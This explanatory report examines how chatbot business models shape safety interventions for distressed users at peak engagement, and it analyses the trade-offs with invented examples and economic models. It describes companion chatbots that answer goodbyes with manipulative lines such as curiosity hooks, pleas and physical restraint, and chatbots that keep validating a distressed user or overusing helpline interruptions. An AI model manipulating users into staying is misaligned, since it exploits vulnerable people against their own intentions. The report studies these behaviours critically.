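# Commercial Incentives and Safety Interventions at Peak User Engagement

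## What are safety interventions at peak engagement, and why might they cost a company money?

People use chatbots, which are programs that converse in text or speech, for work and study, and also for company, advice and comfort, sometimes when they are in serious distress. Companies that run chatbots therefore build guardrails, which are rules or systems that limit what a chatbot does or determine when it must act to protect a user. A safety intervention is what the user sees when a guardrail is triggered, such as a helpline number, a suggestion to take a break, or the end of the session. Some interventions come when the user is most absorbed in the product, and a company that earns money from use may lose revenue by interrupting then.

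Dana, an invented user, asks a chatbot at 23:10 to help her word an email to the man who left her last month. By 00:40 the email is long finished, and she is asking for the fifth time whether he ever loved her. At 01:15 she writes that she can't stop crying and that nobody else listens to her. At 01:50 she writes that she sees no point in waking up tomorrow. Her messages have come faster all night, and the chatbot has answered each one warmly and ended with a question.

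At 00:40, a timer alone would have been enough to suggest a break. At 01:15, a program that estimates mood could have detected the change in hers since 23:10 and passed her to a more careful model. At 01:50, the system should respond to what she has written by referring her to a crisis line, and perhaps do more. If it does nothing, she keeps typing, and the session scores very well on every measure of use.

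The late-night hour is realistic. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) examined the chats of 766 people who had also filled in a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 23:00 and 04:59, compared with 9.7% for the rest. Insomnia or shift work could produce the same pattern, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

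### Engagement, arousal and the peak

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as minutes, messages or days active. Psychologists call the intensity of an emotion arousal. *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* summarises James Russell's widely used model, which places every emotion on a scale of valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and a scale of arousal, from low to high. Joy and fear are both high in arousal, while sadness and fatigue are low. Peak engagement is the part of a conversation in which use and arousal are highest.

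Users can also be in danger on the pleasant side of that map. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a ChatGPT user who, after two nights without sleep, enthusiastically announces that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. Users can be in danger at low arousal too, since a depressed person typing slowly may be in more trouble than an angry one typing fast. Peak engagement covers part of the risk to users, and how large a part is an open question.

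Long use also doesn't always involve high arousal. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic detectors of emotional content on the conversations of about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these people triggered most of the detectors rarely or never. The detectors fired regularly only for the tenth of users who triggered them most, and for a few people they fired in more than half of their conversations. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Those who kept diaries logged sessions of fifteen minutes to four hours, but the chatbot was sometimes just open in the background while they cooked or worked.

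The reverse case is someone who opens the app at two in the morning, types one frantic message and closes it. Sehgal and colleagues found that participants with more depressive symptoms did not simply have longer conversations. (Depression is often a low-arousal state, so this separates distress from length more clearly than it separates arousal from length.)

In the worst cases, high engagement and the need for a safety intervention do seem to coincide. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found that much longer conversations tended to follow messages expressing romance or affection. Affection may prolong a conversation, or people already having a long conversation may grow affectionate. Because all 19 people reported harm, the logs cannot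 show how often similar conversations end well. The way emotional conversations are counted can also exaggerate the link between emotion and length. In the trial that Phang and colleagues ran alongside their study of ordinary use, one emotional message was enough to mark a whole conversation as emotional, so longer conversations were more likely to be marked. They reported the bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

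Companion apps, which are chatbots sold as a friend, partner or character to have a relationship with, are a different setting. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the chat sessions they donated for research, and romantic or intimate roleplay in 68.0%. Customers come to these apps for strong feelings, so a guardrail that acted on every sign of them would be active most of the time.

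### From a notice to a locked door

Interventions differ most obviously in how much of the session they take away.

| Intervention | What the user meets | Can the user go on at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A reminder of the time, or that the chatbot is a program | Yes |
| Crisis referral | Helplines, in a banner or in the reply itself | Yes |
| Change of tone or model | More careful replies, sometimes from a different model | Yes, but the chatbot behaves differently |
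| Forced break | A pause that the user cannot skip | Only when the pause is over |
| End of session | A closed conversation, sometimes a locked account | No |

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows ChatGPT's break reminder, a box that appears during a long session. It contains the question "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, one of which reads "Keep chatting". Pressing that button takes about a second. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses crisis referral. When its system detects talk of suicide or self-harm, a banner offers helplines for the user's country.

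An intervention that changes a chatbot's tone can be very slight. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, the chatbot opens with a phrase acknowledging that things feel intense when the arousal rating is 7 or more. Switching to a different model is a larger intervention. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a slower reasoning model, regardless of the model the user had picked.

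Forced breaks are rarer in chatbots. In *Making AI Chatbots Safer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, J. B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen recounted that Character.AI, a companion app, put a two-hour limit on teenagers' conversations while it phased out open-ended chat for them. An extreme example is *Mind Companion* (2026), an experimental therapy agent. When it detects a crisis, it stops conversing, displays emergency numbers and stays locked until a clinician has reviewed the case.

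This scale measures how much an intervention interrupts use, not how well it protects the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring and then a human reviewer find a serious risk of self-harm, the contact gets a short message, ideally within an hour. That may help Dana more than a locked screen would, and it need not reduce her use at all.

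### Triggers and thresholds

A trigger is the condition that sets off an intervention. A clock trigger responds to elapsed time, so it would treat Dana the same as someone debugging a spreadsheet. A content trigger responds to what a message contains. An emotional-state trigger responds to an estimate of how the user feels, whatever the topic. Designers can combine these triggers. For example, Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an early draft of China's rules for human-like chatbots that had providers assess users' emotions and dependence, step in at "extreme emotions or addiction", and issue periodic break reminders.

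A time-based trigger needs only a clock. For the other two triggers, companies use a classifier, which Anthropic describes as a small AI model that scans active conversations. A typical classifier reads a message, often with a few earlier ones for context, and returns a score. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the intervention follows. Moore and colleagues labelled their chat logs in a similar way, using a language model to score each message from 0 to 10 for how well it matched a description such as "expresses suicidal thoughts". They counted scores of 7 or more as matches for most descriptions, but required at least 9 for those concerning harm because they wanted few wrong labels in the most serious categories. A company screening live conversations might well set lower thresholds for those categories than for others, since missing a suicidal user is worse than showing a needless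 banner.

Suppose a classifier rates Dana's distress at her four moments as 2, 5, 8 and 9, and the threshold is 7. A rule that looks at single messages fires at 01:15. But people exaggerate and joke, and a designer may prefer a running estimate that one odd message cannot swing. *Mind Companion* tracks emotion like this, weighting the newest reading at 0.6 and the previous estimate at 0.4:

new estimate = 0.6 × latest score + 0.4 × previous estimate

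If we treat those four messages as her only ones, Dana's estimate starts at 2 and rises to 3.8, 6.3 and then 7.9. It crosses the threshold at 01:50. The smoother rule delays the crossing by thirty-five minutes.

*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to score the chatbot's replies instead of the user's words. As a language model writes, it gives every possible next word a probability. The method collects the probabilities of a list of emotion words over the whole reply and measures how closely their pattern aligns with a direction learned from dialogues labelled harmful. The score runs from −1 to 1, and one test used a threshold of zero. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that keeps short notes on warning signs for a limited time, so that a harmless-looking request can still raise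 concern if an earlier conversation gives reason for it.

Lowering the threshold for an intervention catches more people in danger but also interrupts more people who are fine. Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify participants with at least moderate depressive symptoms from their language alone. At the default setting, only about a third of the people their model flagged had such symptoms, and it missed just over half of those who did. For a company, setting the threshold is also a commercial decision, because lowering it from 7 to 6, for example, would interrupt more paying customers.

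### The conflict claim and its rival

Branch argues that chatbot companies design for maximum engagement and add protections when lawsuits and investigations change their sums. Vecchione and colleagues hold that users come for care while the companies' incentives favour keeping them in conversation. As a hypothesis that evidence could defeat, the claim has three premises:

1. Risk clusters at peak engagement. Users are more likely to come to harm there than in the rest of their use.
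2. Revenue clusters there as well.
3. Intervening loses the company more revenue than it saves.

All three have to hold for a safety intervention at the peak to be bad business.

OpenAI lent some support to the idea that risk clusters at peak engagement when it acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. ChatGPT might point to a hotline at the first mention of suicide and, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI attributes this to safety training that degrades as a conversation grows, while Branch attributes the same kind of breakdown to the pull of engagement. A transcript would look the same under either explanation, so a chatbot that fails late at night is poor evidence of a commercial motive. Vecchione and colleagues' own findings are hard to reconcile with the premise that risk clusters at the peak. They argue that reliance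 and one-sided validation build up over weeks of unremarkable use, and that much of the harm is already under way by the time a crisis guardrail acts. If they are right, harm becomes visible at the peak, but an intervention there comes late.

How much of a company's revenue comes from peak engagement depends on how users pay and on the product. A flat monthly fee brings in the same amount whether a user stops at 00:40 or at 04:00. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.15%, with some overlap, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even if all of them left, the direct loss of revenue would be small unless they pay far more than the average user. A companion app where most sessions are emotional could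 lose a much larger share of its revenue.

The premise about the balance between losses and savings is the hardest to check, because the drop in minutes and messages is visible immediately, while the savings come from lawsuits and customer departures that never happened.

The rival claim is that protected users stay longer and trust the product more. An intervention that shortens tonight's session would then lower churn, the rate at which users abandon a product or cancel a subscription. OpenAI made roughly this argument in August 2025, saying that people whom ChatGPT really helps will subscribe for the long term and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI was describing its own aims, and in the same statement it said that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which is another measure of engagement. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, users showed no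 meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies written with the safety notes and replies written without them. A guardrail may therefore cost a company almost nothing among people it never interrupts, but the tests leave open how people in Dana's position react. Both claims could also be true, for different users or over different lengths of time.

Direct evidence from chatbots is thin, so researchers and campaigners draw on evidence from older industries. Gambling is the closest commercial parallel. Operators earn money while customers are absorbed in play, and regulators have imposed breaks and limits, so there is a record of compulsory interruptions to study. But unlike a slot machine, a chatbot may be giving a desperate user help, which ending the session can take away. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots in a mental health crisis,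 cites research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., and its respondents found a chatbot easier to reach than a 24-hour text line.

Branch sees chatbots as the next iteration of social media, with flattery and flirtation keeping users engaged as the endless scroll does. Experiments with time limits and prompts on social media therefore offer lessons for chatbots. But a social network mostly arranges what other people have posted, whereas a chatbot company's own model writes every reply. The company can therefore intervene by changing what the model says next, without sending Dana away.

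## When does it pay a company to interrupt a user?

If the company behind Dana's chatbot had ended her session at 00:40 instead of letting it run until 01:50, it would have given up seventy minutes of conversation. The value of those minutes depends on how the company charges. For most chatbots the direct loss is a few cents or less, and sometimes the company saves money. The bigger risk is that an annoyed customer doesn't come back.

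### What one more minute earns

An app that sells advertising earns more when users stay longer, because they see more advertisements. The companion app Talkie depends on advertising. Its Chinese developer, MiniMax, reported in the prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing that Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, took in $18.75 million from January to September 2025. About 60% of that came from advertising, 35% from subscriptions and 5% from purchases inside the app. With about 20 million monthly users, advertising brought in 56 cents per user over the nine months, or roughly 6 cents a month.

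In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), Minh Luong, who built the companion platform OpenCharacter, says his average user spends about 30 minutes a day on it. If Talkie's users talked for as long, an hour of conversation would earn less than half a cent in advertising.

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced at the end of August that the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and that more than 1 billion people used ChatGPT each week, which works out to about $1 per user per year. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer said the annual rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. A shopping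 peak is a poor guide to the rest of the year, but even $3 per user per year is less than a cent a day.

Advertisers disagree about whether the advertisements work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that agencies had been complaining of poor performance only days before OpenAI's August announcement. Yet the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. ChatGPT's advertising business still has plenty of room to grow. 吳 (2026), in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*, a Taiwanese news report on data from the market researcher Sensor Tower, put ChatGPT at nearly 0.5% of US digital advertising spending in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 22% for Facebook and 21% for Instagram.

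Some minutes earn more than others, though. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and an auction then decides which advertiser gets the space. The three largest advertisers in 吳's report are the travel companies Expedia and Booking Holdings and the bank Capital One. They want to reach people who are planning a trip or choosing a credit card, so Dana at 01:50 is probably worth almost nothing to them. ChatGPT may well earn the least advertising revenue from its most emotional conversations. On Talkie, however, such conversations probably account for most of the hours available to sell to advertisers.

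A company earns nothing more when a flat-rate subscriber stays another minute, but it still pays for the computing. MiniMax collects its membership fees in advance and doesn't refund them. Inference, the computing a trained model does to produce replies, made up more than 90% of the company's cost of sales in every year on record. In the first nine months of 2025, cost of sales was 76.7% of revenue. Those figures cover the whole company, including a video generator that must need far more computing than text does, so they probably overstate the cost of running Talkie's conversations.

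A company can still lose money on a subscriber who uses its service heavily. Suppose a subscriber pays $12.49 a month, the lower price at Seewa AI, a one-man companion site that the Bureau also covered. Suppose also that 30 minutes of conversation a day costs the company $2 a month in computing, an invented figure. The company keeps $10.49 a month. But Luong reported that the top 1% of his users spent three to four hours a day on his platform. At three and a half hours a day, computing would cost $14 a month, and the company would lose $1.51. A usage limit would save the company $4 a month for each hour it cut from the subscriber's daily use.

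What a subscription company does want is for customers to stay subscribed. If a customer yields the same margin each month and a constant fraction of customers cancels, the lifetime value, or the profit a company can expect from one user before that user leaves, is

lifetime value = monthly margin ÷ monthly churn

With a margin of $5 a month and monthly churn of 10%, a customer is worth $50. Cutting churn to 9% raises that to about $55.60. The extra $5.60 is more than ChatGPT's advertisements earn from an average user in a year, so a company has good reason to cultivate attachment even if it would rather its users sent fewer messages. The most profitable subscriber keeps paying but rarely opens the app. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that Seewa AI, developed by Noé Campo, automatically emails users who go quiet for several days. The emails draw on the user's last conversation,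 with sample text such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

Free tiers make the time users spend relevant to revenue again. Seewa AI allows ten free messages a day, and a user who wants an eleventh has to pay, possibly in the middle of an emotional conversation. HereHaven, a competitor, gives unlimited free messages and charges for longer replies and more characters, so a long free session brings in no money until the user buys an upgrade.

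Credits, which users buy in advance and spend inside the app, can create the most direct conflict. If each message costs credits, the company earns more with every message, and people in a heated exchange often write faster. At a hypothetical margin of 2 cents a message and three messages a minute, the company would earn $4.20 from Dana's seventy minutes. Such purchases are a small part of the companion business for now, at least at Talkie, where they brought in only $958,000 in nine months.

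Investors pay for much of the industry's growth. MiniMax spent more than two and a half times its revenue on computing for training alone in the first nine months of 2025. Investors can't value a company like that by its profits, so user counts matter a great deal. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), the seventh edition of a ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, orders products by monthly visits and monthly active users, and adds a ranking by spending only in this edition. Dana adds one to a count of daily or monthly users with her first message. Three hundred more messages don't change the count, and a forced break lowers it only if she then stays away.

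This may be why a company that tracks returning users could accept an intervention that one that sells ads or messages would resist. Developers don't necessarily see it that way. Luong said the aim in his part of the industry was to "just maximise engagement", presumably because long sessions are the easiest sign that people will return.

### What companion apps earn

Companion apps have many users but little revenue by the standards of the AI industry. Consumers spent $82 million on them in the first half of 2025, according to Appfigures data in Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025). Revenue per download had risen to $1.18 from $0.52 a year earlier, and the top tenth of the 337 apps earning money took 89% of the revenue. By comparison, Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) forecast that purchases in all AI apps would pass $4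 billion in the first half of 2026.

Revenue estimates differ enormously depending on what they include. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, put the UK companion sector's revenue at about £1.3 billion in 2024, the Bureau reported. That is more than ten times what Appfigures projected for the entire world a year later. The two estimates can't cover the same set of products, so multiplying one by a user count from the other would give a meaningless result.

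The most recent company figures are for MiniMax. The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* reports that its consumer products, including Talkie, took in $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, about double the year before. In forecasts collected by S&P Global (2026), analysts expected revenue per paying user to rise from $22 in 2025 to $40 in 2026. This average varies widely between products. Dividing revenue from subscriptions and purchases by the number of paying users, using figures in MiniMax's prospectus, gives about $5.40 per paying user for Talkie over nine months, and about $56 for its video generator.

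Moore of Andreessen Horowitz found that 4.5% of US consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026, and that the top tenth of spenders accounted for about half of all consumer spending on AI. These spenders mostly buy tools for coding, office work and creative projects. So the customers who bring in the most money for a general chatbot are mostly not people in Dana's situation.

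Companion apps get mainly time, rather than money, from their users. DatingNews, citing Sensor Tower, reported that Americans spent about 580 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2025, and gave a 2026 figure of 705 million hours, compared with 280 million for dating and social discovery apps. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* put average daily use of Character.AI at up to 93 minutes, more than TikTok's. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) counted between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month to companion websites worldwide, but found that the average session lasted only 3.5 minutes, far too short to trigger a break reminder.

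These numbers give a rough upper limit on what an hour of use is worth. If Americans used companion apps as much in the second quarter of 2025 as in the first, they used them for about 1.16 billion hours in the half-year. Consumers worldwide spent $82 million on the apps over the same months, or at most 7 cents an hour if Appfigures and Sensor Tower count roughly the same apps. The true figure must be lower because the hours exclude users in other countries.

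The average matters less if vulnerable people are also the heaviest users. Public Citizen cites a Harvard Business School case study reporting that the companion app Replika found in its own research that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as trauma, terminal illness or divorce. Under a flat fee, these users would cost the most to serve and limiting their sessions would save the company money, but under per-message pricing they would bring in the most revenue.

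### A decision rule

A simple calculation puts these sums next to the harm an intervention might prevent. It needs six quantities, all for one user at one moment:

- *p*: the chance of serious harm if the company does nothing
- *e*: the fraction of that harm which the intervention averts
- *H*: the size of the harm in money
- *s*: the harm share, the fraction of the harm that the company itself pays for
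- *m*: the margin that the company loses by intervening, including later churn
- *u*: the loss to a user whom the company interrupts needlessly

The expected harm that an intervention prevents is p × e × H. The company saves only its share of that, so a company interested purely in profit acts when

p × e × s × H > m

Society as a whole saves all of it, but loses both the company's margin and the users' time and goodwill. It gains when

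p × e × H > m + u

(Strictly, *u* should apply only to the users who would have been fine. At the risks discussed here that is nearly everyone, so the difference is negligible.)

The numbers in this example are invented. An interruption loses the company $0.02 of advertising and raises the chance of losing a $50 customer by one percentage point, an expected loss of another $0.50, so m = $0.52. Suppose the interruption costs the user u = $1, a case of serious harm costs society H = $1 million, interrupting prevents e = 10% of cases, and the company bears s = 1% of the cost of harm. Then, for each case of serious harm that would otherwise have happened, interrupting saves the company $1,000 on average and saves society $100,000. The company gains from interrupting when the risk of serious harm is above 0.52 ÷ 1,000, or about 1 in 1,900. Society gains when the risk is above 1.52 ÷ 100,000, or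 about 1 in 66,000.

At intermediate levels of risk, interrupting a user is worth it for society as a whole but not for the company. Suppose Dana's risk of serious harm is 1 in 50,000 at 00:40, 1 in 5,000 at 01:15 and 1 in 500 at 01:50. Intervening would be worth it for society at all three times, but the company would wait until 01:50.

The company's threshold divided by society's is m ÷ (s × (m + u)), or about 34 in the example. This gap depends only on the harm share (s), the lost margin (m) and the nuisance to users (u). The monetary value of the harm (*H*) and the effectiveness of the intervention don't affect it, because they change both thresholds by the same proportion. Doubling *H*, for example, halves both.

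| Case (invented) | m | s | Company acts above | Society gains above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $0.52 | 1% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 66,000 |
| Interruption leaves cancellations unchanged | $0.02 | 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 98,000 |
| User pays for each message | $4.70 | 1% | 1 in 210 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Company pays for about a third of the harm | $0.52 | 34% | 1 in 66,000 | 1 in 66,000 |
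| Company pays for all of the harm | $0.52 | 100% | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 66,000 |
| Interruption saves 10 cents of computing | −$0.10 | 1% | Any risk, even zero | 1 in 110,000 |

Nearly all of the conflict in the starting example comes from the one percentage point of extra churn. Without it, the company's threshold is only about twice society's. A large company could measure the effect on churn by giving the intervention to a random half of eligible users. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a rise in monthly churn from 10% to 11% takes about 14,000 people in each group. OpenAI easily has that many users in distress. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users in total, so a developer like Campo can only guess at *m*, and may base his guess on the drop in minutes of use that he sees.

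Courts or lawmakers could raise the company's harm share, *s*, which would bring its threshold for interrupting closer to society's until *s* reaches m ÷ (m + u), here 34%. At that share the two thresholds are the same. Above it, the company interrupts too much, because it pays for the harm it fails to prevent but not for the nuisance it causes. For example, suppose a company pays for all of the harm and a user's risk is 1 in 100,000. Interrupting her prevents $1.00 of expected harm and costs the company $0.52, so the company does it, even though the total cost to society, including the nuisance to her, is $1.52. When people complain that a chatbot offers them a helpline whenever they mention a sad film, they may be describing this kind of excessive interruption.

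When *m* is negative, limits are profitable even if the company has no concern for safety. A company that saves ten cents of computing each time it cuts someone off will do so even when the user is at no risk and loses a dollar's worth of conversation. Such a company would set its limits by computing cost, which is no better than a clock for detecting distress.

The same arithmetic affects which intervention a company picks. Suppose a helpline banner prevents 2% of the harm, costs the company 2 cents and causes users 5 cents' worth of annoyance, while a forced break has the same effects and costs as in the starting example. The company switches from the banner to the break only when the risk exceeds 1 in 1,600, although the break is better for society once the risk exceeds about 1 in 55,000. A company can therefore intervene at quite low risks and still use too weak an intervention, and counting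 how often it intervenes wouldn't reveal the problem.

The social side of the rule has two serious problems. First, it treats all of *m* as a loss to society, but if Dana cancels and subscribes to a rival, most of her $50 just goes to the rival. If we count only the lost advertising and the nuisance, society's threshold falls to about 1 in 98,000, and the harm share at which over-interruption begins rises to 51%. Second, if the rival has weaker guardrails, switching may undo the protection. The intervention then averts less harm than it seemed to, and *e* is smaller for both the company and society.

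A company also can't observe *p*, so it must estimate the risk from a classifier's score. To set a threshold for interrupting users at risks near 1 in 66,000, it would need records of a great many conversations and reliable information about what happened to those users afterwards.

### Two models of products people can't put down

The decision rule covers a single moment and treats *m* as given, but economists have built models that explain where *m* comes from. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that wants its users to be happy but can only see how long they stay.

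The user in this model has two selves: an impulsive one that reacts to each item, such as a post or video, and a forward-looking one that knows what it wants from the session. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically goes on to the next one. The forward-looking self can decide whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

Let *g* be the chance, after each item, that the forward-looking self still has something to gain from another. Let *r* be the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, a quality that Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Each item is worth *v* while the interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. A session then has a useful part, with an average length of 1 ÷ (1 − g) items, followed by a stretch that the user doesn't want, with an average length of r ÷ (1 − r). The net benefit to the user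 is

(v − W) ÷ (1 − g) − r × W ÷ (1 − r)

and if this is negative, the forward-looking self doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2, W = 1 and g = 0.9, moreishness has the following effect.

| Moreishness (r) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A company that watched only the middle column would think it was doing well at each step up to 0.9, but at 0.92 its most engaged user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

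This suggests how *m* could be negative for a chatbot over a longer period than most tests cover. If a break gives the forward-looking self a chance to decide, it works like a cut in moreishness. Lowering moreishness from 0.9 to 0.8 shortens the session by five items and moves the user well away from the point of quitting. A two-week experiment would probably record only the lost items.

But longer sessions aren't always a bad sign. If a company improves its content so that users stay interested for longer, both engagement and benefit rise, and the company can't tell from session length which kind of change it has made. Moreish content may also be better content, in which case engagement and benefit rise together for a while before diverging. Caution is also needed because the model treats items as independent of one another, whereas a conversation builds on itself. The model leaves out dependence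 that grows over months, because past use doesn't change what the user will want later. It also gives the forward-looking self an accurate idea of what a visit will be worth, which is a lot to assume of someone in crisis.

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models platforms that each choose how addictive to be in order to maximise profit. The platforms are free to use and earn revenue from the time users spend on them. A more addictive platform is less worth joining, but once a user has joined, each extra minute is more tempting. Users see how addictive each platform is, then decide which ones to join and how to divide their time.

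In one of the paper's examples, a user who spends time *a* on a service with addictiveness *d* gets a benefit of 1 − exp(−(a − d)), minus 0.5 for each unit of time she spends. Her net benefit is highest at a = d + 0.69, so she stops there. If the service isn't addictive (d = 0), she spends 0.69 units of time and her net benefit is 0.15. A monopolist can raise *d* to 0.31 before she would refuse to join. At that level she spends 1.00 units, about 44% more, and her net benefit is zero.

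Ichihashi and Kim show that competition makes services less addictive when users have plenty of spare time, because a user with an alternative can leave. When users' time is already full, a platform can grow only by taking time from its rivals, and more competition makes services more addictive. This may well be true of companion apps, which compete with sleep, work and each other for a few hours in the evening. If addictive features also improved the service, competition would make services better, and a chatbot's warmth and attentiveness could be such features for some users.

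Time limits also have mixed effects. In the monopoly example, a cap of 0.69 units completely removes the company's incentive to make its product addictive. With several platforms, a suitable cap on total time can reduce that incentive but never remove it, because the platforms still compete for shares of the time. A separate cap for each platform would work better. Users can't get the same result by limiting themselves, because one person's restraint doesn't change how a company designs its product.

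Companies might gain from a limit on addictiveness that applied to all of them. In the model, if making a service more addictive is expensive enough, every platform earns more under a shared limit than when each chooses freely. The trade-off is worse for a company that adds breaks on its own, because some of the minutes it gives up go to its competitors.

The two models differ on the effect of flat fees. In Ichihashi and Kim's version with prices, a company's income no longer depends on how long people use its service, so it makes the service as good as possible, with no addictiveness, and charges for it. But when total time is fixed and platforms compete, users are better off with free, somewhat addictive services than with excellent paid ones. A company like the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model could charge a flat fee and still make its product harder and harder to stop using, because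 it would mistake longer sessions for satisfaction.

Subscriptions to companion apps also differ from the flat price in the theory. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the user decides whether to pay before the service has any influence over her, and she knows what it will do. A monthly subscriber decides again at each renewal, after weeks of conversation with a character she may have come to love. A company can profit from that attachment even if it loses money on every extra minute she talks.

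## What do companion apps do at emotional high points and goodbyes?

When a user says goodbye, the company doesn't need a timer or classifier to interrupt the session. If Dana had typed at 00:40 that she was going to bed, the app could simply have replied "good night". But companion apps often reply to goodbyes in ways that make it harder to leave, and researchers have measured how much longer people stay as a result. The evidence about other emotional moments, such as arguments and breakups, is much weaker and comes mainly from interviews, user reviews and a complaint to a regulator.

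### Replies to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues ran the main studies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) classes manipulative replies to a goodbye as a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own intentions. Some new laws forbid chatbots to discourage users from taking breaks. The team first found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps said goodbye before leaving, and that people did so more often after longer conversations. The rest presumably closed the app without giving the chatbot a goodbye to answer.

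The team then audited six apps. In each test they exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot in a fresh conversation, sent a stock goodbye and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies per app, and two people independently checked each one for manipulation. Manipulation appeared in 37.4% of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, which brings the overall rate down to 31%. Flourish is a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit.

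Flourish shows that a chatbot can let people leave, but one app isn't enough to establish that its legal form is the reason. It also has a different purpose and probably attracts different users. The tests covered only a new user's first four exchanges, which are far from peak engagement. Someone like Dana, after months of nightly conversations, might get gentler or worse replies than the testers did.

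### What keeps people talking

To measure the effect of these replies, the team ran an experiment with 1,161 people. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then sent a ready-made goodbye. Jessie replied at random with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The most effective line was a curiosity hook, which promised one more thing before the user left.

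| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint (the character grabs the user's arm) | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
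| Neediness (a plea not to be left) | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The last column comes from a separate experiment on backlash.

The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that engagement after the goodbye rose by as much as 14-fold. The table shows an average of 3.60 messages compared with a baseline of 0.23, which is nearly 16 times as many. The 14 probably comes from the increase alone, which is about 14.7 times the baseline. The multiple is so large because the baseline is tiny. At an average of 0.23 messages, at least 77% of the people who got a friendly farewell sent nothing more. The hook added about 82 seconds and a little over three messages. Some of that is automatic, since a user who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to ask for it.

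Participants also rated how they felt when reading the reply, and the researchers estimated how much of each line's effect each feeling explained. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. For all five lines, anger explained part of the increase in messages and words but none of the extra time, which is consistent with short bursts of protest. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. These estimates are less certain than the effects themselves because the researchers randomised the replies, not the feelings.

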